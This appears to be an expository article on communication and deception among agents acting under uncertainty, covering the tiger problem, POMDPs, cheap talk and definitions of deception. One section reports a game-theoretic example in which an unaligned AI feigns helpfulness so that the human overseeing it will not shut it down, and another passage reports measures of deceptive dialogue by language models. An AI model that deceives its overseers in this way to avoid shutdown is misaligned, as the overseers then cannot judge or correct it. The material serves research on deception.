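# Honest and deceptive messages between agents that act under uncertainty

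## Agents that observe, act and send messages

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and the study of language all work on communication under uncertainty. They study agents (people, robots or computer programs) that can send each other messages and must act in a situation none of them sees in full. An agent can learn from a message something its own senses missed, but the message can also be mistaken or a lie, and the agent often can't check it before acting. Researchers ask when agents gain by telling each other the truth, when they gain by misleading each other, and how the receiver can tell the difference.

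Most of the theory comes from planning under uncertainty and game theory. Planning under uncertainty, a branch of AI that borrows from operations research, describes how an agent should form beliefs from unreliable evidence and act on those beliefs. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes when one party has reason to believe another.

### One agent and a tiger

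The usual teaching example is the tiger problem. Later authors cite *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) for it. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

The *state* is the set of facts that matter to the decision but that the agent cannot see, which here means whether the tiger is on the left or the right. An *action* is one of the three things the agent can do. An *observation* is noisy evidence from the agent's own sensors, here a growl whose side the agent sometimes mishears. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a given state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) sets the reward at 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening.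 A *belief* is the agent's probability distribution over the states. With two states, a single number is enough to specify it, such as the probability that the tiger is on the left.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when it gets new evidence. Suppose it hears correctly 60% of the time, as in *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020). It starts with no idea where the tiger is, so its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Then it hears a growl from the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left and the agent heard correctly is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability that the tiger is on the right and the agent misheard is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The new belief that the tiger is on the left is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, or 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

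When the agent hears a second growl from the left, it updates its belief from 0.6 instead of 0.5. The weights of the two cases are now 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the belief becomes 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. A third growl from the left raises it to 0.77. The belief rises slowly because the agent's hearing is poor. The agent needs seven growls in a row from the same side to reach 0.94. With the 85% hearing accuracy in the 2005 paper, two growls would be enough to reach 0.97. A growl from one side exactly cancels a growl from the other, so an agent that has heard one from each side is back at 0.5.

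An agent with only one move left should open the right-hand door only if it believes with probability above 0.9 that the tiger is on the left. If that probability is *p*, opening the door brings 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average and listening brings −1, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.9.

### From one planner to several

The general model behind this example is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward function, and two tables of probabilities: *T*, for how likely each action is to turn one state into another, and *O*, for how likely each observation is in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. After action *a* and observation *o*, the agent's new belief *b′* is

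*b′(s′)* ∝ *O(o | s′, a)* × Σₛ *T(s′ | s, a)* *b(s)*

where ∝ means "proportional to": the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The growl calculation above is this formula for a tiger that stays put. The belief carries everything useful in the agent's past, so a plan only has to say which action to take at each belief.

Planning then means assigning a value to each belief. A belief's value is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the beliefs that follow, with later rewards usually discounted slightly. An agent with several moves left will therefore give up 1 unit of reward to listen, because listening leads to beliefs at which opening a door has a high expected reward.

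A *decentralized* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, extends the POMDP to several agents that share one reward but have separate observations. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots that clear rubbish from an office. A small bin needs one robot and a large bin needs both, and neither robot knows what the other has sensed. Although the agents share a goal, the problem is much harder than the one-agent version, because an agent would need to know everyone's actions and observations to update its belief by the formula above, and it knows only its own. Its plan therefore has to specify an action for every possible history of its own observations. With three actions and two possible observations, as in the tiger problem, one agent has 2,187 such plans for a game of three steps and more than 600 trillion for a game of five.

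The shared reward also rules out any conflict of interest. If each agent has its own reward function, the best joint plan for one agent may not be the best for another. The *interactive* POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in their 2005 paper, handles this by planning from the point of view of one agent, whose beliefs cover both the physical state and the other agents' beliefs, abilities and rewards.

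An agent could instead treat the other agent as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tried this on the tiger problem by adding a small chance at every turn that someone else opens a door. The agent does worse because the tiger may have moved between one growl and the next, and the agent can never learn anything about who is opening the doors.

Modelling another agent properly leads to an infinite regress, because *i* has beliefs about *j*'s beliefs, which include beliefs about *i*'s beliefs, and so on. Practical methods stop at a fixed number of layers, called the *reasoning depth*. An agent at the lowest layer models nobody and plans with an ordinary POMDP, an agent one layer up models that agent, and so on. This can take a lot of computation. If an agent considers ten models of the other at each layer, Gmytrasiewicz estimates that a depth of three requires solving about a thousand POMDPs. Another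 limitation is that an agent can only model others as reasoning less deeply than itself, even when they reason more deeply.

### The tiger game for two

Nair and colleagues turned the tiger problem into a game for two agents in 2003, and it has been a standard test case since. Both agents face the same two doors, and each can open the left door, open the right door or listen. A pot of gold has replaced the prize. Gmytrasiewicz uses the following rewards, which each of the two agents receives in full:

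| What the two agents do | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the right door | 20 | −50 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | 20 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, the other opens the right door | 9 | −101 |
| One listens, the other opens the left door | −101 | 9 |

If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the next growl gives no evidence of where it is. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent separately hears a growl, which indicates the correct side 60% of the time. (Oliehoek and Amato describe the same game with the same rewards, but with growls that are correct 85% of the time.) An agent that was listening when the other opened a door gets no sign that the door was opened. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes a variant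 in which doors creak, which gives the listener a hint that its earlier information about the tiger is now useless.

In the table, each agent's best move depends heavily on the other's. Suppose agent *i* believes with probability *p* that the tiger is on the left and, for simplicity, that only the current step counts. If *i* expects *j* to listen, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 9*p* − 101(1 − *p*), which exceeds the −2 for listening only when *p* is above 0.9. But if *i* knows that *j* is about to open the right-hand door, *i* should open it too, whatever it believes about the tiger. Doing so brings 20 if the tiger is on the left and −50 if it is on the right, while listening brings 9 or −101 and opening the left-hand door brings −100 in either case.

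So *i* badly needs to know what *j* is going to do, but can learn little about this by listening. Suppose both have listened once and *i* heard a growl from the left. Gmytrasiewicz calculates what *i* should now believe about the tiger's location and what *j* heard: 0.36 that the tiger is on the left and *j* heard it there, 0.24 that the tiger is on the left but *j* heard it on the right, 0.16 that the tiger is on the right but *j* heard it on the left, and 0.24 that the tiger is on the right and *j* heard it there. Agent *i* is therefore 60% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 52% sure, barely better than chance, that *j* also heard it there.

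### Messages

In Gmytrasiewicz's version, the agents can communicate. At every step, each agent chooses a physical action and a message, which may be silence. The message is an action for the *sender* and an observation for the *receiver*. Unlike opening a door, sending a message doesn't change where the tiger is. It can change only beliefs, so it is worth sending only to the extent that those beliefs lead to better physical actions later, for instance when two agents that trust each other open the right door several steps sooner.

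A message in this model is a statement of probability, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6". The sender need not believe it. In most work on Dec-POMDPs, by contrast, messages need no meaning of their own. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of one agent that can chalk a mark on a blackboard and another that can see the mark. Whoever computes the team's joint plan also decides what the mark stands for. This works for a team with one designer, but agents with separate goals have no such planner, and the receiver has to judge for itself how much to trust a message.

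Gmytrasiewicz uses an example about the weather to show what determines how far you should believe a message. You are leaving your hotel in Palo Alto and expect about 60 degrees Fahrenheit. Your friend Joe checks his phone and tells you it is 45. What you should now believe depends on your *prior belief* (how confident you were of 60 before he spoke). It also depends on *how well informed* Joe is, since his weather app may be set to Chicago, and on *how sincere* he is, since he may be a prankster who wants you to wear a winter coat. If he then puts on shorts, that is also evidence, because it suggests he does not believe his own report.

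In simplified form, the three combine by multiplication:

P(state and sender | message) ∝ P(message | sender's belief) × P(sender's belief | state) × prior

The first factor on the right is the sender's sincerity, the second is how well informed the sender is, and the prior covers both the state and what sort of agent the sender might be. Even a perfectly honest sender's message is useless as evidence about the state if its hearing is no better than chance. The same is true if the sender hears accurately but its messages have no connection with what it heard. Sincerity is the hardest of the three to quantify because it depends on what the sender wants, so the full update on a message has to include a model of the sender's rewards.

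### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

Economists have also studied this problem. They call messages of this kind *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can still matter because people act on it, and their actions affect payoffs even though the words do not do so directly. They call the conclusion that cheap talk is worthless a verbal confusion.

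One example is a job interview. A firm, Rayco, wants to put an applicant, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely. In the right job, a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 and Rayco gets 1, while a low-ability Sally gets 1 and Rayco gets 3. In the wrong job, both get 0. Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her as well.

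This outcome is an *equilibrium*, a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines it for games with messages by three conditions. The sender picks the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver picks the action that serves it best, given what it believes after the message. The receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's actual plan by Bayes' rule, at least for messages the sender uses.

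The same game has other equilibria, some of them harmless. For example, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and if Rayco knew the code, she would end up in the same job. In another equilibrium, Rayco ignores everything Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job, which brings it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally then may as well talk at random, and if she does, Rayco can learn nothing from what she says and is right to ignore it. This is a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one, however well the two sides' interests agree.

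Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd in Sally's case. They argue that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for Sally, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make a related complaint about equilibria in general, that there may be many of them with no clear way to choose. The interactive POMDP avoids the choice by having each agent predict the other and respond as well as it can. In Gmytrasiewicz's version, the agent at the lowest layer, which models nobody, takes messages literally, and agents at higher layers reason from that literal reading. How a receiver interprets a message therefore depends on how many layers of reasoning it has above the lowest one.

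## What makes a message sincere, true, informative or deceptive

A message is *sincere* if it matches what the sender believes, and *true* if it matches the state. It is *informative* to the extent that it would shift the belief of a rational receiver, meaning one that knows how the sender chooses its messages. It is *deceptive* if the sender uses it to give the receiver a false belief and gains from that belief. People don't distinguish these properties in everyday speech, because most people who speak sincerely about ordinary things are also right. When agents have poor sensors or conflicting goals, a message can have some of these properties without the others.

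### Six messages about a tiger

Suppose the tiger is behind the right-hand door. The sender hears growls correctly 85% of the time. The receiver has heard nothing, so its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, and it has to open one of the doors. A sender who is a friend wants the receiver to avoid the tiger, while a foe wants the receiver to open the tiger's door.

Suppose a growl comes from the right. A friend that mishears it and says "left" is sincere, but its message is false. Joe is in the same position if his weather app is set to Chicago. A foe that hears the growl on the left and says "right" to mislead is lying, but its message happens to be true.

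A foe can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose it has heard six growls, four from the right and two from the left. Two of the four cancel the two from the left, and the remaining two make the foe 97% sure that the tiger is on the right. It tells the receiver only that it heard two growls from the left. A receiver that assumes the foe heard no others becomes 97% sure that the tiger is on the left.

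Silence can have the same effect, because the receiver updates on it as on any other message. If the receiver expects a warning whenever the sender hears a growl on the right, silence suggests that the sender heard it on the left. A foe that heard the growl on the right can therefore mislead the receiver by keeping quiet.

The last two cases depend on distrust. If the receiver knows the sender is a foe and ignores the message, the lie has no effect. If the receiver instead expects the foe to say the opposite of what the foe heard, the foe can try a double bluff by truthfully saying "right", so that the receiver concludes that the tiger is on the left.

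| What the sender does (tiger on the right) | Sincere | True | Receiver's new belief in "left" | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend mishears and says "left" | yes | no | 0.85 | no |
| Foe mishears and says "right" to mislead | no | yes | 0.15 | failed attempt |
| Foe reports only two of six growls | yes | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| Foe withholds a warning the receiver expects | neither | neither | 0.85 | yes |
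| Foe says "left" and the receiver ignores it | no | no | 0.5 | at most an attempt |
| Foe says "right" to a receiver that expects a lie | yes | yes | 0.85 | yes |

The beliefs in the table depend on what the receiver assumes about the sender, and in several rows the receiver's assumption is wrong. Informativeness is how useful a message is to a receiver that assumes correctly, so it depends on the sender's whole plan and not on one message. Suppose the sender names the side it heard with probability *q* and otherwise names the other side. A receiver that knows *q* and hears "left" should assign probability 0.85*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*) to the tiger being on the left. This probability is 0.85 if the sender is always sincere, 0.5 if it lies half the time, and 0.15 if it always lies. A sender that always lies is as useful as one that is always sincere, because the receiver can reverse the message,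 so a foe has to mix truth and lies to keep a rational receiver ignorant.

A message can also carry information that isn't in its words. Gmytrasiewicz gives the puzzle of Cheryl's birthday, in which Cheryl lists ten possible dates, then tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. The 18th and the 19th each occur only once in the list, in June and in May, so Albert can be sure about Bernard only if the month is neither June nor May. That leaves five dates. Bernard replies that he now knows the birthday, which leaves three, and Albert says that he now knows it too, which leaves 16 July. Neither of them has named a month or a day, and the deduction works only if both are sincere.

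### Sincerity as a probability

The sincerity factor in Gmytrasiewicz's update is *p(m | θ)*, where *m* is the message and *θ* covers the sender's beliefs, sensors and rewards. He derives this probability by assuming that senders tend to choose what pays them. Leaving out physical actions, the formula is

*p(m | θ)* = exp(*λU(m)*) / Σₘ′ exp(*λU(m′)*)

where *U(m)* is the reward the sender expects from sending *m*, and *λ* is how reliably it picks the best option. At *λ* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *λ* grows it almost never picks a worse message. Take *λ* = 1, two possible messages, and a sender that believes the tiger is on the left. If it expects to gain 2 more from saying "left" than from saying "right", it says "left" with probability 0.88. If it expects to gain 2 less, the probability is 0.12.

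This handles most of the tiger cases well. A friend that misheard scores as high for sincerity as one that heard correctly, because hearing errors enter the receiver's update as a separate factor. Silence is covered because it has a probability like any other message. The double bluff is covered because *θ* can include how the sender expects the receiver to interpret its words.

"Sincerity" is a slightly misleading name for the term. The formula describes how a sender's messages depend on its beliefs, and the messages of a sender that always lies depend on its beliefs as closely as those of a sender that never lies. A receiver needs this dependence to update by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't determine which messages are deceptive. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a closer study of deception to future work.

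### Deception without intention

Bond and Robinson (1988), in *The evolution of deception*, define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. The communicator need not intend anything, or even have a mind. Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, adopt this definition for robots because it also covers the unintentional deception found in biology. Their example is a grasshopper whose colours make it look like rock and moss. A predator sees the colours, concludes that no grasshopper is there, and doesn't attack. The camouflage works only on an animal that hunts by colour, and a robot with an infrared camera would still find the grasshopper.

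The main example is a military robot that hides from enemy soldiers in one of three corridors and leaves muddy tracks towards another, which makes a wrong corridor look like the right one. A soldier gains 10 by searching the right corridor and loses 10 by searching a wrong one.

The tracks are real, and only the conclusion the soldier draws from them is false. The definition covers this case, the selective report, the withheld warning and the double bluff only if "false communication" includes false conclusions as well as false words. Under either reading, the friend that misheard isn't deceiving anyone, because it loses along with the receiver. But a foe that misheard and reported honestly would count as deceptive if its mistakes tended to benefit it. That isn't a problem in a theory of grasshoppers, but it is for a receiver that wants to know whether the sender is trying to mislead it.

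In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) also avoid relying on intentions and explicit beliefs, because it is contentious whether machines have them. They compare what the receiver does with what it would do if it could see the relevant fact itself.

In their main example, an AI system is equally likely to be "aligned", meaning that it shares a human's preferences, or unaligned. Only the AI knows which it is. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned AI. Either kind also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 for keeping an aligned AI or shutting down an unaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise.

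If the AI helped only when aligned, the human would shut down any AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then get 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping. So in equilibrium both kinds of AI help, and the human never shuts them down.

Ward and colleagues define the incentive to deceive in three steps:

- The AI has an incentive to *influence* the human's decision if some worse policy for the AI would have led the human to decide differently.
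- It has an incentive to *signal* its type if it would have no such influence over a human who could see the type directly.
- It has an incentive to *deceive* if, in addition, a human who could see the type would act differently from how the human acts now.

All three hold in the example, and the human earns 0 on average but would earn 1 if they knew the AI's type. Ward and colleagues also prove more generally that, with two players, if the sender affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's decision, the receiver does best when the sender is truthful.

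The definition is very broad. In a second example, an AI earns its reward by making precise predictions about whether a diamond is in a vault, in coordinates the human can't understand. The AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance, but by this definition it still has an incentive to deceive. In a third, an AI that wants to prevent a nuclear launch can pass on or block an intelligence report it hasn't read. If the report probably predicts an attack, the human would launch without it, so the AI passes it on. If the report probably doesn't predict an attack, the AI blocks it, which the definition also counts as deception.

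The definition even classes the sincere friend as deceptive. The receiver relies on what the friend says, but in 15% of cases it would open a different door if it could see the tiger, and that is enough to meet all three conditions. This happens because Ward and colleagues compare the receiver's action with the facts, not with what the sender believed. They also discuss a definition based on honesty, which would exclude the unread report but give weaker assurance, because a system could deceive others by first manipulating its own beliefs.

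A lie that nobody believes is easier to account for than a double bluff. If the receiver ignores every message, all messages are equally good for the sender, so the sender has no incentive to try to influence the receiver. A double bluff works only if the receiver has misjudged the sender's plan, but in equilibrium the receiver responds to the sender's actual plan.

A later definition, from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), brings back belief and intention but defines both in terms of behaviour. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver has a false belief about the proposition, and the sender doesn't believe the proposition. For example, a weak army defends its position so that an attacker takes it for a strong one. The effect on the attacker counts as intentional because the army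 would retreat if the attacker were going to hold back anyway. The friend that misheard counts as honest under this definition because it believes what it says, while the selective report and the double bluff both count as deception.

### Measuring the listener's belief

Another approach is to measure how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call this *belief misalignment*. They had language models hold conversations in which, for example, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The state is a list of facts, such as whether the house has a garage, and a separate language model estimates what the listener believes about each. The score is

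(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the speaker's messages

where the distance is the sum of the listener's errors over all the facts. In the tiger example, the foe's selective report moves the receiver's belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.97 when the true value is 0, so it scores 0.47. Counting false statements, another method they tested, would give it 0. An older measure, *deceptive regret*, adds up the changes in belief whatever their direction, so a correct report from a friend with 85% hearing and a mistaken one both score 0.35. Belief misalignment gives the correct report −0.35 and the mistaken one 0.35.

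Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were, so that the measures could be compared with ordinary judgment. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with the ratings, deceptive regret at 0.74 and the count of false statements at 0.61. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

The measure has other limits as a definition. The friend who misheard gets a positive score, because only the effect counts. A speaker who leaves the listener's existing false belief uncorrected scores 0, although Abdulhai and colleagues point out that some philosophers regard this as deception. And because the score is divided by the number of messages, a false belief created over ten messages scores a tenth as much as the same belief created in one.

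*Formalizing Deception*, an online essay, defines deception by its effects alone. In its example, a police officer questions a suspect, and an all-knowing observer wants the officer to reach the right verdict. A statement is deceptive if the observer would prefer that the officer not hear it. An innocent suspect may therefore be deceptive when admitting to being the last person seen with the victim, but is not deceptive when getting away with an invented alibi. The essay acknowledges that both results are odd, but defends the definition because the officer cares most about making the right decision. One reader objects that the officer might reasonably want never to hear a lie, even one that makes her beliefs more accurate, and the definition gives her no way to express that preference.

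### Signals without literal meaning

So far, words such as "left" have had a fixed meaning. Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error may start without any shared words, so there is no literal meaning for a lie to contradict. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which colonies of genetically similar robots evolved signals that helped them cooperate. When the robots were genetically different and the researchers selected individuals instead of whole colonies, some robots evolved to signal falsely that they were near food. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, explain this as a way to reduce competition for the food.

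We can call such a signal false only because other robots respond to it in a settled way. A signal is therefore false on a given occasion if the receiver's usual response is one it would not choose if it could see the state. It is deceptive if the sender uses it because that response benefits the sender. In Farrell and Rabin's job interview example, a low-ability Sally who said "swordfish" would be lying only if Rayco already took the word to mean high ability. This definition also fits drongos, birds whose false alarm calls scare other animals away from food.

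A receiver settles into responding to a signal only if responding has benefited it in the past. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that a receiver at the lowest layer could take a weighted average of its old belief and the message, and give messages more weight as relying on them brings rewards. Suppose half of all places have food, and a signal has come with food 90 times out of 100. A receiver that approaches when it gets the signal usually finds food. If cheats then raise the number of false signals from 10 to 90, with still 90 true ones, only half the signals come with food and the receiver might as well pick a place at random. Once it stops responding, the signal no longer means anything and can't be used to lie.

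A sender that uses a signal in a new way may be lying, or the agents may be changing their code. One way to tell is by how the sender does once receivers adapt. It was deceiving them if it gains only while they keep responding in the old way, but the code has changed if it does as well or better after they adapt.

Some biologists doubt that signals need to inform receivers. *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?* in The Scientist explains that signals may have evolved to provoke responses that benefit the signaller, whether or not they benefit the receiver. For example, a male hooded warbler's song might lead a female to mate against her own interest. The definition by response can still apply, because it compares the receiver's action with the one it would take if it saw the state, and doesn't require the receiver to hold beliefs.

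### The definition used from here on

From here on, a message is deceptive if the sender sends it because it expects the receiver to form a false belief that benefits the sender. This is close to the 2023 definition, except that a failed attempt still counts and the false belief has to benefit the sender. A message that only keeps the receiver from learning something, as in the shutdown example, is concealment. Silence can be deception or concealment, depending on whether the receiver draws a false conclusion from it.

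A definition of deception should include the sender's purpose mainly because honest mistakes and deception call for different responses. When a message turns out to be false, the receiver has to decide whether to trust the sender's hearing less or its goals less. If the definition counted every false belief as deception, the receiver would treat a friend with poor hearing as a foe. Belief misalignment is still useful for measuring how much damage a message did.

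A sender can "expect" an effect without consciously thinking about it. For an agent that plans, "expects" means that it sends the message because of the effect it predicts on the receiver's belief. For an agent that has learned or evolved its signals, it means that the agent uses the signal in that state because the receiver's response has been beneficial in the past.

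## How sincere messages help agents with a shared goal

When two agents always receive the same reward, sending messages that take nothing from that reward cannot lower the best result they can reach, because they can ignore the messages and follow any plan they had before. If the team's best plan has everyone report honestly, a sender also gains nothing by lying, since a lie cannot improve that plan and the sender shares any loss it causes.

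Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that there is always a best plan in which agents are honest. If agents keep quiet or lie under some plan, they could instead each report their true observation at every step. Each agent would then know what all the others observed, so it could work out what they would have sent under the old plan and act as it would have acted on those messages. Honest agents can therefore do at least as well as under any other plan, and they often do better because they also have the information that the old messages left out.

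The proof assumes that sending a message carries no penalty, and that each message can hold a whole observation and reaches everyone instantly and intact. It also assumes that the agents remember everything they have seen and heard, and share the same model of the world. Real teams rarely meet all these conditions.

### Two ways to gain from a message

A one-move version of the tiger game shows where the gain comes from. Two agents that hear correctly 85% of the time have each heard one growl, and they have one move left. If they can't talk and each opens the door away from its own growl, they choose different doors 25.5% of the time and lose 100 each. Their average reward is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.2, so they do better to listen and take −2. Messages change the best plan:

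| Messages before the move | Best plan | Average reward for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both listen | −2 |
| One agent reports its growl | Both open the door away from that growl | 9.5 |
| Both report their growls | Open the door away from the growls if they agree, otherwise listen | 12.8 |

In the middle row, the receiver follows the sender even if it heard the opposite growl. When the growls conflict, the receiver believes the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, but it knows which door the sender is about to open. Opening the same door brings −15 on average, while listening brings −46.

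So each agent still acts on a single growl, as it would without messages, but now both act on the same one. Acting on the same growl accounts for 11.5 of the 14.8 points that the two messages add, and the other 3.3 come from having more evidence about the tiger. A message can therefore help a team even when the receiver learns little about the state from it, because it lets the receiver predict what the sender will do.

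### The team as a single agent

If the agents share every observation, they all hold the same belief, and the team can plan as a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe use this to convert the team's problem into an ordinary POMDP, in which each action combines the agents' actions and each observation combines their observations.

The conversion makes planning easier in a precise sense. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem:

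- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square or cube of the size.
- *NP* contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- *PSPACE* contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
- *NEXP* contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

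A problem is *complete* for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning for a team without messages is NEXP-complete. The exact question is whether two or more agents have a joint plan that earns at least a given reward within a given number of steps. Pynadath and Tambe showed that free messages reduce this to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent with a POMDP. How much the messages help depends on what the agents observe:

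| What the agents observe | Without messages | With free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP |

The tiger game belongs in the third row. For the second row, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. Once they exchange positions, both know the full state. In the first and last rows, the agents have nothing to tell each other because they either all know the state already or are all equally ignorant of it, so messages don't change how hard the problem is.

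Sharing what they hear makes planning easier for agents, even though it increases the number of possible plans. In a three-step tiger game, the 2,187 plans open to each silent agent make about 4.8 million pairs, while a single agent that hears both growls and controls both moves has more than 10²⁰ plans. Instead of comparing whole plans, the single agent can work backwards from the last step and choose the best pair of moves at each belief separately. Only five beliefs can arise in those three steps, because the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. Silent agents can't plan this way, since the best move for one depends on what the other will do after growls that the first never learns about.

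The drop from NEXP to PSPACE depends on messages carrying no penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein allowed a penalty for sending messages, and found that adding messages left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. If the penalty is high enough, no agent sends any messages, so the cases to solve still include the hard problems without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that when agents can talk directly, exchanging observations is enough for the best possible joint plan. Orders, promises and statements of intent add nothing if every agent already knows the plan and all the observations.

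### Reaching the right door three steps sooner

Gmytrasiewicz follows two agents through a longer game in which each growl is correct only 60% of the time. Both know that they have the same rewards. They listen at step 1, and from step 2 each also sends its current belief that the tiger is on the left. Each message arrives one step later. In his example, every growl comes from the left.

At step 3, agent *i* has heard two growls, which alone would give it a belief of 0.69. It also receives *j*'s message of 0.6. If *j* is sincere, the only history that fits this message is that *j* heard a growl from the left. Agent *i* adds that growl to its own two and arrives at 0.77, the belief it would have if it had heard all three itself. Each later message adds one more growl in the same way.

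| Step | Growls *i* knows of without messages | Belief in "left" | Growls *i* knows of with messages | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 7 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.94 | | |

With messages, *i* reaches 0.94 at step 5 and opens the right-hand door. Without them, it would have to wait until step 8, and each agent would lose 6 points from the three extra steps of listening.

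This is a lucky run, since even when the tiger is on the left, seven growls in a row come from the left less than 3% of the time. With mixed growls, both versions take longer, but the messages still nearly double each agent's evidence at any step.

The time saved is the smaller part of the benefit. How much *i* gains by opening the door also depends on *j*. At a belief of 0.94, if *j* is certain to open the right-hand door too, *i* can expect

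0.94 × 20 − 0.06 × 50 = 15.8

If there is a 10% chance that *j* opens the left-hand door instead, the value is

0.9 × 15.8 − 0.1 × 100 = 4.2

And if *j* keeps listening while *i* opens the door alone, it is 0.94 × 9 − 0.06 × 101 = 2.4.

At step 5, *i* and *j* know each other's first three growls, but *i* doesn't know *j*'s latest one. If it came from the left, *j*'s belief is also 0.94, and if it came from the right, *j*'s belief is 0.88. Either way, *j* has no reason to open the left-hand door.

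An agent that reaches 0.94 at step 8 without messages is much worse off, because it has strong evidence about the tiger but hardly any about its partner. There is a 31% chance that most of *j*'s seven growls came from the right. If *j* also waits for a belief of 0.94 before opening a door, there is only about a 3% chance that it is ready to open the right-hand one. So *i* would almost certainly open the door alone and earn about 2.4 points instead of a possible 15.8.

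### Counting each growl once

To get these numbers, *i* has to work out which part of each message is new. At step 4, *j* reports 0.77, which corresponds to three growls from the left. Only one of these is new to *i*. The other two are the first growl *i* heard, which *j* learned about from *i*'s message, and the first growl *j* heard, which *i* already knows about.

A receiver that treated each message as independent evidence would count the same growls repeatedly. If both agents did this, *i* would count three growls at step 3, seven at step 4 and fifteen at step 5. Its belief at step 5 would then be 0.998 instead of 0.94, because it has evidence of only seven growls by that point.

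Besides making the agents overconfident, the repetition counts the oldest evidence most often. By step 5, each agent's first growl would count four times. Suppose both agents misheard the first growl as coming from the right, and heard every later one from the left. Counted correctly, *i* has five growls from the left and two from the right, so it should believe "left" with probability 0.77. With the repetitions, it has seven from the left and eight from the right, and its belief in "left" is 0.4. Both agents would then favour opening the tiger's door, even though all their messages were sincere.

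Gmytrasiewicz's literal receiver averages the message with its own belief, which leads to the opposite mistake. If two agents have each heard one growl from the left, both believe 0.6, and the average is also 0.6, although the two growls together justify 0.69. An average can never be higher than the more confident of the two beliefs, so it leaves out the extra support that comes from independent witnesses agreeing.

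Gmytrasiewicz's full update avoids both errors because *i* keeps track of what *j* believes and why. This requires *i* to know how well *j* hears. A reported belief of 0.77 could come from three growls at 60% accuracy or from one growl at 77%, and *i* can separate old evidence from new only if it knows *j*'s accuracy. A simpler solution is for agents to report the growls they heard instead of their beliefs, as in Pynadath and Tambe's proof.

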